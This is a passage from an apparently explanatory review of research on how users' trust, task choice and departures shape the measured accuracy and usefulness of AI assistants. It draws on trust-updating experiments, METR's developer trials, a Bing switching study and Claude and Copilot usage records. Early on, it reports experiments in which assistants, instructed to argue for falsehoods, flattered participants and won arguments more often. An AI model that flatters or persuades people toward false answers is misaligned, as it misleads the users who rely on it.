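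People also needed some prior knowledge to notice whether an answer was accurate. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one to people who were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive to people who were 50% sure. People usually consult an assistant about things they don't know, so the one-point figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

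The link between accuracy and use should therefore vary widely between products. People who dictate a message know what they said and can see a wrong word at once. People who ask for medical or financial advice may learn whether it was right months later, or never. If users cannot detect accuracy at all, whether they leave cannot depend on it, and the covariance between use and accuracy from this source is zero. They may instead respond to something else, such as flattery. When the language model flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that it would win the argument were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

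"Reliance" in these experiments means ending up with the assistant's answer, and participants could not refuse to talk to the assistant. They earned nothing extra for being right. The assistants also had instructions to argue for falsehoods, and may have defended them more skillfully than a model defends an ordinary mistake. Everyone in the first three experiments was an undergraduate at one US university. The fourth used an older online sample, but those participants always received feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students.

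### How far beliefs move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people revise their opinion when they learn that an output was right or wrong. In the experiment, 240 US adults worked through three tasks, in varying order, with a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials.

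In each trial, participants chose whether to let the assistant answer or to answer themselves. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The researchers compared these estimates with a standard formula for rational learning:

**belief = (S × starting belief + number of successes) / (S + number of trials)**

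S measures how firmly a person holds the starting belief, which they weigh as if it came from S earlier trials. The researchers inferred S by asking participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

For example, someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should drop to about 64% after one error. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula implies, or about three points in this example. Even someone who followed the formula exactly would adjust slowly. After all ten grammar trials, with three correct answers, they would still believe the assistant is right 50% of the time, well above the true 30%.

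In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of reports did not change after feedback. The reports that did change moved by about 95% of what the formula implies. The average of one half therefore combines many unchanged reports with a smaller number that changed by nearly the full amount.

But people's beliefs can change even when their reports don't. For example, someone who rounds to the nearest ten might privately lower their estimate from 70% to 67% after one error and to 64% after another, but report 70%, 70% and 60%. The first error would seem to have had no effect and the second too large an effect, although each lowered the belief by three points. The 95% figure leaves out changes that were too small to make someone move the slider, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention.

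People may also have grown tired of answering the same question. About 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task, and roughly 30% in later ones. Fatigue could explain this, but so could ordinary learning, since each new trial should matter less as evidence accumulates.

Some of the flat reports probably do reflect fixed opinions. Participants who never moved the slider in 30 trials saw feedback that contradicted their stated beliefs as much as it did for other participants. Correct first guesses don't explain why they never moved it, because their estimates were about 30 points away from the assistant's true accuracy at both the start and the end, while everyone else's average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

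Participants' stated beliefs predicted what they did in the next trial. They handed more questions to the assistant when they thought it was accurate, and fewer when they were confident in themselves. The original study's estimates imply that someone who lets the assistant answer half the time when they believe it is 30% accurate would do so about 76% of the time if they believed it was 90% accurate and were equally confident in themselves.

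If people's beliefs matched the true accuracies of 30% for grammar and 90% for pictures, and they used the assistant at the two use rates above, the covariance identity implies that observed accuracy would be 66%, compared with 60% over both tasks. If the use rate equaled accuracy, as in the simplest retention rule, observed accuracy would be 75%. People's actual response would therefore inflate observed accuracy by 6 points rather than 15, and slow learning would reduce the inflation further.

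The reanalysis provides less evidence on whether people with flat reports kept using the assistant. Reports changed in 30% of the trials in which participants delegated and in 33% of those in which they did not, but participants chose whether to delegate before they saw the feedback. Biswas and colleagues leave modelling beliefs, reports and delegation together to later work. People who abandon a real product stay away partly because they don't see its later successes, but participants in the experiment who answered for themselves still saw whether the assistant would have been right.

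Some errors seem to do more lasting harm than these averages suggest. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a stated level of confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was right. For one group, however, the system gave wrong answers with high confidence in the eleventh to fifteenth questions. Afterwards, that group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who had not seen these errors, and earned about a quarter less per answer.

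In a follow-up that varied the number of these errors, people who had seen five judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. They still bet less (5.3 cents compared with 6.8), so they had relearned how to judge the system's answers without regaining their confidence. Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a small bet is more direct evidence that they doubted their own judgment than that they thought the system was inaccurate.

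Five errors in 60 answers raise the overall error rate only from 30% to about 36%. A retention function that depends on average risk would therefore leave out much of this effect, which came from high-confidence errors occurring together.

### From one task to another

A person who gives up on dictating messages to a voice assistant may still use it for timers or may stop using it altogether, depending on how they generalize from the outputs they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced a way to measure this, the "human generalization function," which describes how strongly a person believes a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

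In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw the model's response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. When they paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates. They used more of those pairs as the survey went on, so the full dataset overstates how often a single answer affects a person's view of another task.

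On pairs it had not seen, BERT ranked a random pair that changed people's minds above a random pair that did not 81% of the time. Its predictions suggest that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across randomly drawn pairs, the average predicted probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. BERT also predicted that a right answer to an easy question would do little to raise people's expectations about a hard one, while a wrong answer would lower them.

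This kind of reasoning can make a more capable model do worse on the inputs people give it. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users correctly conclude that the first model can do only arithmetic, but when they see the second solve advanced problems, they assume it can do everything easier, including single-variable calculus.

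| With 100 questions of each kind | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it could answer correctly | 100 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Questions users give it | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers to those | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers to those | 0 | 100 |
| **Observed accuracy** | **100%** | **67%** |

The second model can answer every question the first one can, and more. Whether its users are worse off depends on how much harm errors do. If a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does more harm, users would be better off with the weaker model, because they understand its limits.

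To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models released by the end of 2023 on how well people's predicted beliefs matched what the models could do. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for users who need only 50% confidence before relying on a model, and it still ranked first for users who need 90%. For users who need 99%, it ranked last at 0.379, just below the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so GPT-4's low score means people would have expected slightly more success on the questions it failed than on those that weaker models failed.

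The evidence that this effect is possible is stronger than the evidence for its size. The gap between the best and worst scores at 99% is about one point on a hundred-point scale, and it was calculated using beliefs that BERT predicted from one earlier answer. Nobody in the survey chose which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's generalizations to change as they learn more about language models, so the ranking of these eight models is weak evidence about current systems.

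The other two experiments followed the same people across tasks. In Biswas and colleagues' original study, people whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. This could be because trusting people give high estimates every time. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new starting estimate, which is better evidence that experience carried over because the order of tasks was random. However, the assistant's accuracy was fixed for each task, so the effect of a 30% success rate cannot be separated from the effect of having just done the grammar task.

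Biswas and colleagues treat judging the assistant afresh on each task as rational, but some carry-over is reasonable when people have nothing else to go on. Participants were using what appeared to be one assistant, and in ordinary life a system that fails at one task may well be worse at others. Dhuliawala and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed trivia with math questions and made the system confidently wrong about only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other.

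Carry-over changes the kind of selection a developer faces. For example, a product might be right 90% of the time on one task and 60% on another. If people judge the tasks separately and use the product for each at a rate equal to its accuracy on that task, observed accuracy is 78%, as in the earlier example with two groups. If they form one overall opinion and use the product 75% of the time for both tasks, observed accuracy is 75% and the bias disappears. But the product then loses inputs it would have handled well, and people who mostly do the harder task may stop using it completely.

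### Updates that move the errors

When a developer updates a model, what users have learned about its weaknesses can stop being true. Bansal and colleagues identified this problem in a 2019 paper on the tradeoff between an update's performance and its compatibility with what users have learned.

A hypothetical model is always right on one half of a person's inputs and right 50% of the time on the other half. The person has learned this, so they use the model for the first half and do the second half by hand without mistakes. An update then makes the model 90% accurate on the first half and 95% accurate on the second. Its accuracy over all inputs rises from 75% to 92.5%, but the person keeps working as before, so the share of their finished work that is correct falls from 100% to 95%. The developer sees accuracy on live traffic fall from 100% to 90%.

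The new errors are also easy to miss, because there is a 35% chance that the model will answer all of the person's next ten inputs correctly. By the learning formula above, someone who has already seen 100 correct answers should still put the model's accuracy at about 99% after the first error. That formula assumes that the model hasn't changed, so telling users about the update would give them a reason to be less sure of their old estimate. They would also need to hear that the model has improved on the second half, because they no longer give it those inputs.

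### Expectations as well as performance

People may judge a model against what they expected of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models to write image prompts, a job inquiry and humorous acronyms. Before they began, a third read an accurate description of their model, a third read that it was a more advanced model, and a third read that it was a less advanced one.

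The descriptions affected people's ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence. After the three tasks, the difference between the groups had narrowed, but overselling a model still left people with a better impression of it. Participants produced better work with better models, whatever the description, but the quality of their work did not predict how their ratings changed. Ratings rose among people who said that the model had exceeded their expectations or who had become more confident in working with it.

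Part of this result may come from how the variables were measured. Saying that a model beat one's expectations is almost the same as saying that one's opinion of it improved. Quality was harder to measure. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Grades this noisy can hide a real connection between quality and ratings, although they did distinguish strong models from weak ones.

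If expectations matter this much, the most accurate service may not keep the most users. A group that expects 95% accuracy and gets 90% could leave faster than one that expects 50% and gets 60%. The covariance between use and accuracy would then be negative, and accuracy measured on live traffic would understate the model's accuracy. Jones and colleagues found that people rely heavily on language models from the start, which suggests that many users could be disappointed, provided they can tell when an answer is wrong.

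### What short paid tasks can show about long-term use

Random assignment allows these experiments to show that people rely on a model less because they know about its errors, which usage records alone can rarely establish. The experiments cannot measure the rate at which people stop using a model, since participants were paid to finish and could not drop the assistant for a month or switch to a competitor. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues could answer without the assistant, but this is closer to choosing which tasks to give a model than to quitting it.

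The experiments also had to use large differences in accuracy, because people cannot detect small ones in a few trials. A model that is 80% accurate has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten answers right, while one that is 90% accurate has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right. Many people would therefore rank the two models wrongly after ten trials, even with perfect feedback and memory. The assistants in these experiments differed by 30 percentage points or more, or had records of zero, two or four correct answers out of four. Real differences can be much smaller, like the gap of at most 9.4 points between British accents described earlier.

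Someone who dictates messages every day for a year will see enough errors to notice a gap of that size, so long use could make people respond more strongly to accuracy than they do in the laboratory. It could also weaken their response. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use a system in bursts, and that the time between uses may soften their distrust. In their experiment, the next answer came within seconds, and the session took less than seven minutes on average.

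## Field experiments on who uses a system and who refuses to go without it

In two trials, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked software developers to give up an assistant they already relied on, a request that participants in the laboratory experiments did not face. By late 2025, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR stopped trusting its estimate of how much AI helped them.

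### Developers who were slower with AI and felt faster

In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks of about two hours each.

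Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The slowdown applies to a few experts working on code they knew very well, with tools that are now far out of date. Their mistaken belief that AI made them faster matters more for self-selection. They had worked both with and without AI for months and still could not tell which was faster. They never saw the same task done both ways, so they lacked the kind of feedback that changed people's reliance in the laboratory. A retention function based on measured performance would predict that they use AI less, but their own estimates gave them good reason to continue.

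### Selection before randomization

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
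|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was missing data. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

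Developers decide which tasks to submit before a coin flip assigns each one to be done with or without AI. The coin flip makes the two groups alike on average, so the comparison is fair for the submitted tasks. It cannot measure what effect AI would have had on the tasks developers kept back.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer submits all 60 of the first kind but only 10 of the second, the trial would correctly estimate the average saving on submitted tasks, about 11%, but not the 23% average across all 100.

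The covariance identity gives the same answer if the share of tasks submitted replaces the use rate and time saved replaces accuracy. The covariance is negative because developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial understates the average benefit. Usage records from everyday work would overstate it, because the same preference leads developers to use AI on those tasks. A developer who used AI only for the 40 tasks that suit it would save 50% of the time on them.

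METR infers that its follow-up probably underestimates how much AI speeds up developers. It believes the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be the most interesting.

Unfinished tasks are a separate problem because they arise after tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This can bias the comparison even for submitted tasks. Suppose each side of the trial has ten jobs that would take 2 hours without AI and ten that would take 10 hours, and AI halves the time for all of them. The averages should be 6 hours without AI and 3 with it. If developers abandon half of the long jobs they have to do without AI, the first average falls to 4.7 hours, and AI appears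 to save 36% of the time instead of 50%. METR can partly correct for this by adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take, but that does not help with jobs that turn out to be longer than expected.

METR judged this problem less serious than the withheld tasks. It also had trouble measuring how long tasks took, because developers who run AI agents often work on something else while they wait.

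### Lower pay or better tools

METR cut developers' pay by two thirds between the trials, which could also explain why they became choosier about which tasks they submitted. The effect of lower pay is hard to separate from that of better AI because both lead developers to hold back the same tasks.

Suppose a developer would do a task anyway, in h hours with AI or H hours without it. Submitting the task earns pay for every hour worked but carries a 50% chance of having to do it the slow way. The expected pay is the hourly rate times (H + h)/2, and the expected extra time is (H − h)/2. The developer therefore gains by submitting the task if

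**hourly pay / value of an hour to the developer > (H − h) / (H + h)**

The right side is always below 1, so someone who values an hour at $100 would submit every task at $150 an hour. At $50, the same person would hold back any task they could do more than three times as fast with AI. The pay cut alone would remove the tasks on which AI helps most from those submitted. Better tools would also remove tasks if pay stayed at $50, because AI would speed up more of them past that threshold.

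Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that the pay cut contributed. The two trials cannot separate these causes, because pay fell while the tools improved. METR could separate them by randomly assigning developers different pay rates. The calculation also leaves out how unpleasant people find working without AI. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone who feels that way might refuse at either rate.

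### Estimating the effect of the missing tasks

METR's inference about the direction of the bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time on average. But they could misjudge the average and still rank their tasks correctly by how much AI helps.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked METR's inference using its published data. AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This supports the inference only weakly, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose a cutoff that produced a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

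TFD also made a rough allowance for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown effects near the top of the range in the data. For the missing developers, it started from the 25% reduction estimated for the developer who gained most. This gave an overall reduction of about 20%, which TFD presents as an illustration, not a correction.

The assumption that half the data are missing is hard to justify from METR's figures, because 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, not the share of tasks they held back. But AI could save much more time on the missing tasks than on any in the sample. Cutting a job from 20 hours to 2, for example, saves 90%. The overall saving depends mostly on how much of developers' work consists of such jobs, which METR did not record. If they made up a tenth of the work, measured in hours without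 AI, and AI saved 6% on everything else, the overall saving would be 14%. If they made up three tenths, it would be 31%.

### Trials that let everyone keep AI

Some of the alternatives METR has considered would reduce one kind of selection but increase another. For example, it could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks. But keen users would be even less likely to join, because they would risk losing AI completely. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to take part.

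METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI and the same task, so participants had no reason to stay away for fear of losing AI and could not withhold tasks. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The design compares only the two models, so it cannot show how much either one improves on working without AI, and results on one script may not apply to other work.

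Surveys are another option, but they have selection problems too. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with it, and said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The salary figure measures how attached people are to AI, which can differ from how much it helps them, as the first trial showed. METR suggests giving the salary question real consequences by taking away some respondents' access for a month.

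### Errors that make people give up

The developers in the first trial still trusted tools that had slowed them down. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people can also lose trust in a system that usually works well, depending on what its mistakes look like.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey picks from a stock of answers that people have checked, showing the one whose question best matches the user's. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to the wrong question. From real conversations, they chose five pairs of failures in which two users asked for the same thing in different words. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much easier to excuse. For example, two users wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car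 to install the seat, and the other got advice on the best brand of baby food.

In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five conversations. The first three contained good answers and were the same for everyone. The last two were failures, and each participant was randomly assigned to see either the understandable version or the strange one.

| | Understandable errors | Strange errors |
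|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot in the next three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

After the failures, people who saw strange errors lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the other group did, and their trust fell 75% more. The evidence on the choice of link is fairly strong, but the evidence on later use is weaker because it comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. Dreyfuss and Raux identified these users by internet address, so they would have missed anyone who came back through a different connection.

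If two groups of users see the same error rate but one gets stranger errors, that group will probably leave faster. A retention function that depends only on the error rate would predict the same outcome for both groups. In that case, equalizing error rates would not equalize departures.

The participants read strangers' conversations, so the experiment measures first impressions rather than the decisions of regular users. Because everyone saw two failures, it cannot show how many more people would have chosen Dewey if it had made no mistakes.

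Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to people judging AI as they would judge a person. Someone who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably not worth asking again, but Dewey doesn't match text the way a person would, and most of its answers are useful. In a related laboratory experiment, they had participants assign math problems to a person or to ChatGPT 60 times and showed them only the result of their choice. Humans solved 78% of the problems that people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use ChatGPT only for the hard problems, which gives an overall success rate of 72%.

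At the end, 34% of participants chose ChatGPT for both kinds of problem, apparently because they assumed that anything good at hard problems must be good at easy ones. That share was 15% when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" instead of giving it a name and a human manner. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a product's presentation can affect which inputs people bring to it.

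### Paying people to try a rival search engine

People who have left a system, or never tried it, have no recent experience to judge it by. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by paying Google users to switch to Bing. The experiment began in spring 2024 and used a browser extension to record the searches of 1,461 desktop users in the United States for two months.

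One randomly chosen group had to pick a default search engine and received help with changing it. About 1% of the Google users in this group picked Bing. Another group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of those offered $10 switched. After the two weeks, they had to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing.

People who accept $10 to use Bing may have already liked it more, so comparing the full groups is safer. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's share of searches was 22% among everyone who received an offer, including those who turned it down, and 2.5% among those who had only chosen a search engine. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

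Most Google users who had the chance to switch saw no reason to, and some changed their minds only after using the alternative for two weeks. A developer who improves a model for a group that has already left may therefore wait a long time for the group to notice.

The experiment also tested whether people respond to the quality of the results. For half of those offered $10, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page, putting the best ones at the bottom. Among people who accepted the offer, clicks on the top result fell from 24% to about 9%, and ratings of Bing improved much less than they did with the normal order. Yet Bing's later share of searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2. A weak response to quality would also fit the finding that people who went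 back to Google had initially clicked on Bing's results as often as people who stayed.

Some people stay with a service because they never get around to leaving. A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, those who had switched still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Of those still using it, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. A service can therefore retain many of its users even when a good number of them are dissatisfied.

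In Hashimoto and colleagues' theory, groups can stay in balance when users are indifferent to quality, but not when they are only inattentive. If all users forget to reconsider in some rounds, the share who leave and the sensitivity to risk shrink in the same proportion, so the feedback loop still runs, but more slowly. Web search users seem to be somewhat indifferent and somewhat inattentive.

### How much more data improves search results

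Use can also improve a system's quality. A search engine learns from its users' clicks, so Google's larger audience should help it give better results. To measure this effect, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and followed them for a year from January 2022. They estimated how the probability of a click on the top result changed as Bing accumulated searches for each term.

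The researchers followed each search term over time. Comparing common terms with rare ones would have been misleading because many common searches, such as "facebook.com", are also easy to answer. But the people who search for a term can change. When news breaks, early searchers may want to read about it, while later ones may only be checking a date and have no need to click. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing changing its results or their order.

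More searches improved the results, but with diminishing returns, since each doubling of the number of searches added about the same improvement. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than their other findings because it depends on strong assumptions about why clicks change.

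Combining the two halves gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Reversing the search results cut clicks on the top link by 15.3 points and Bing's share by 3.4 points. At the same rate, a 1.3-point gain in clicks would add about 0.3 points to Bing's share among people who had tried it, and less than one point even at the high end of the uncertainty range for the response to quality. Allcott and colleagues' simulation, which lets quality and use affect each other, also finds that sharing Google's data would barely change market shares. Their findings suggest that Google's lead comes more from people's lack of experience with Bing than from a cycle of more users and better search results.

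The feedback loop is weak between two large search engines but could be stronger between groups of users. If the relationship between the number of searches and the quality of results is logarithmic, going from 10 searches to 20 improves the results for a term as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. A small group with its own search terms could therefore get much worse results after losing a few members, while the same loss would barely affect a large group's results. On Bing, 38.7% of searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. Allcott and colleagues estimated how data affects results for search terms, but did not test whether a group's results get worse after some of its members leave.

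## Usage records from deployed systems

METR's trials lost developers who refused to work without AI. Usage records include such people and everything they asked, but omit people who didn't use the system and tasks that users didn't give it.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers one week of Claude use in November 2025, when most of it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It draws on a sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million requests from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It also estimates how long a task can be, in the time a person would need, before Claude fails half the time. METR publishes a similar figure for a fixed set of software tasks.

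### One model, three task lengths

| Source of the tasks | Who chooses them | What the estimate covers | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | METR | The model working alone | About 2 hours |
| API | Businesses | Single requests and replies | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Individual users | Whole conversations | About 19 hours |

For the two usage figures, the researchers had Claude judge from each transcript whether the task had succeeded and estimate how long a skilled person would have taken without AI. They grouped the transcripts by task, using O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does, and fitted a straight line relating success rate to task length. In the API data, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more, and the line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In Claude.ai conversations, the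 success rate fell much more slowly, so the researchers extended the line until it reached 50%, at about 19 hours.

Because the line extends so far, small changes in its slope greatly change where it reaches 50% success. The average Claude.ai conversation involved a task of 3.1 hours, and 67% succeeded. A line from that point reaches 50% at 19 hours if success falls by 1.07 percentage points per hour of task length, at about 14 hours if it falls by 1.5 points, and at about 26 hours if it falls by 0.75.

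The API figure depends on how much weight each task gets. The average API request involved 1.7 hours of work, and 49% of requests succeeded. A line fitted to individual requests must pass through those averages, so if longer requests succeed less often, it would fall to 50% success before 1.7 hours, which is below METR's figure. The published line uses one point per O*NET task and apparently weights the tasks equally, although one task, fixing errors in software, makes up a tenth of the traffic.

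Both estimates also depend on Claude's grading of its own work. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of chats in which users had sent feedback, and checked the API version with internal and synthetic data. They describe the measures as directionally accurate, which is enough to conclude that long tasks fail more often than short ones, but estimating the task length at which success falls to 50% takes more precision. If Claude overrated its success by five percentage points at every length, the API estimate would fall from 3.5 hours to about 2, and the Claude.ai estimate from 19 hours to about 14.

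### Task choice, splitting and correction

Even with perfect grading, the usage figures would not measure the same thing as METR's. Anthropic's summary of the study says that users bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work. The full report says only that observed success will overstate capability if users avoid tasks they expect to fail. It also suggests that people in a chat break long jobs into steps and correct Claude along the way.

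These explanations can produce identical records. Suppose the model, working alone, completes 40% of all ten-hour jobs, but 60% of the ten-hour jobs in chat transcripts succeed. Any of the following would account for the difference:

- **Task choice.** The model completes 60% of one half of the jobs and 20% of the other half, and users bring only the first half.
- **Splitting.** Users divide every job into two parts, and the model gets each part right 77.5% of the time.
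- **Correction.** Users bring every job, and they rescue a third of those that fail at first.

If a company told the same staff to use Claude for all its ten-hour jobs, the success rate would fall to 40% under the first explanation and stay at 60% under the other two. If it ran the model without the staff, the rate would be 40% under all three. Grading Claude's first reply separately from the final result would help isolate the effect of correction. The effect of task choice is harder to isolate because there are no transcripts of jobs that nobody brought to Claude.

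Appel and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth may explain why 67% of chats succeed but only 49% of API requests do. The gap could also have other causes. Computer and mathematical tasks make up 52% of API use but 36% of chats, and software requests succeed less often than average even in chats. Some API records also come from the middle of a longer exchange, and the grader sees only one request and one reply.

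Task choice could even make the chat figure too low. Claude estimated that users could have done 96% of their personal planning and everyday tasks without help, but only 82% of their software tasks. The success rate was 78% for the personal and everyday tasks and 61% for the software tasks. If people turn to Claude mostly when they are stuck, like the radiologist who consults a model only on the hardest scans, the tasks they bring are harder than their usual work.

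### Experienced users and those who left

If people learn which tasks suit a model and how to ask for them, success should rise with experience. Anthropic (2026) tested this with a million Claude.ai conversations from February, comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. They were also 7 points more likely to be for work, and the prompts took more education to understand.

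Part of that gap came from the choice of tasks. When the researchers compared conversations within the same narrow type of request, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. After they also controlled for the model, the country and whether the purpose was work, study or personal, it was about 4 points.

These controls make the tasks more alike, but the people may still differ. Experienced users might have become better at using Claude, or early adopters might have been more skilled from the start. Less successful users might also have left. According to the report, its data do not cover people who signed up a year ago and then quit.

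Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half the people who sign up have successful conversations 80% of the time, the other half 60%, and nobody improves. Under the simplest retention rule, each person's chance of staying after each round equals their success rate. After four rounds, 27% of the original group remains, and average success among them is 75%, up from 70% at the start.

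To separate learning from departures, researchers have to follow the same people. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most people's records would start with their first conversation. They then grouped people by the number of days they had used it, from one to 50 or more, and sampled from each group.

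Over a person's time with Copilot, the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task rose by at most 2%. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as this increase and were present from the first conversations. Frequent users also had higher completion rates for the same kind of task, by 19 points for summaries and 8 points for analysis.

On this evidence, prior skill and departures probably explain more of Anthropic's gap than learning does. But the comparison is between different products, and Copilot in 2024 gave people less to learn than Claude did in 2026. Hicke and Tomlinson also measured completion with a weak tool, an AI classifier they tested on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two human raters agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. Many of those the classifier marked as incomplete had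 no definite task, as when a person typed only "Hi".

That weakness also limits what we can conclude from the study about why people leave. Users with low completion early on tended to use the chatbot on few days later, which is what we would expect if bad results drove them away. But someone who types "Hi" and never comes back may have had no use for a chatbot.

This kind of selection can also affect training data. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share their conversations, and other researchers have since used the data to fine-tune models and build benchmarks. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resembled the most active Copilot users more than typical ones. Even among the least active WildChat users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% among the least active Copilot users. A developer who used WildChat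 to train a model for the general public would be fitting it largely to enthusiasts.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

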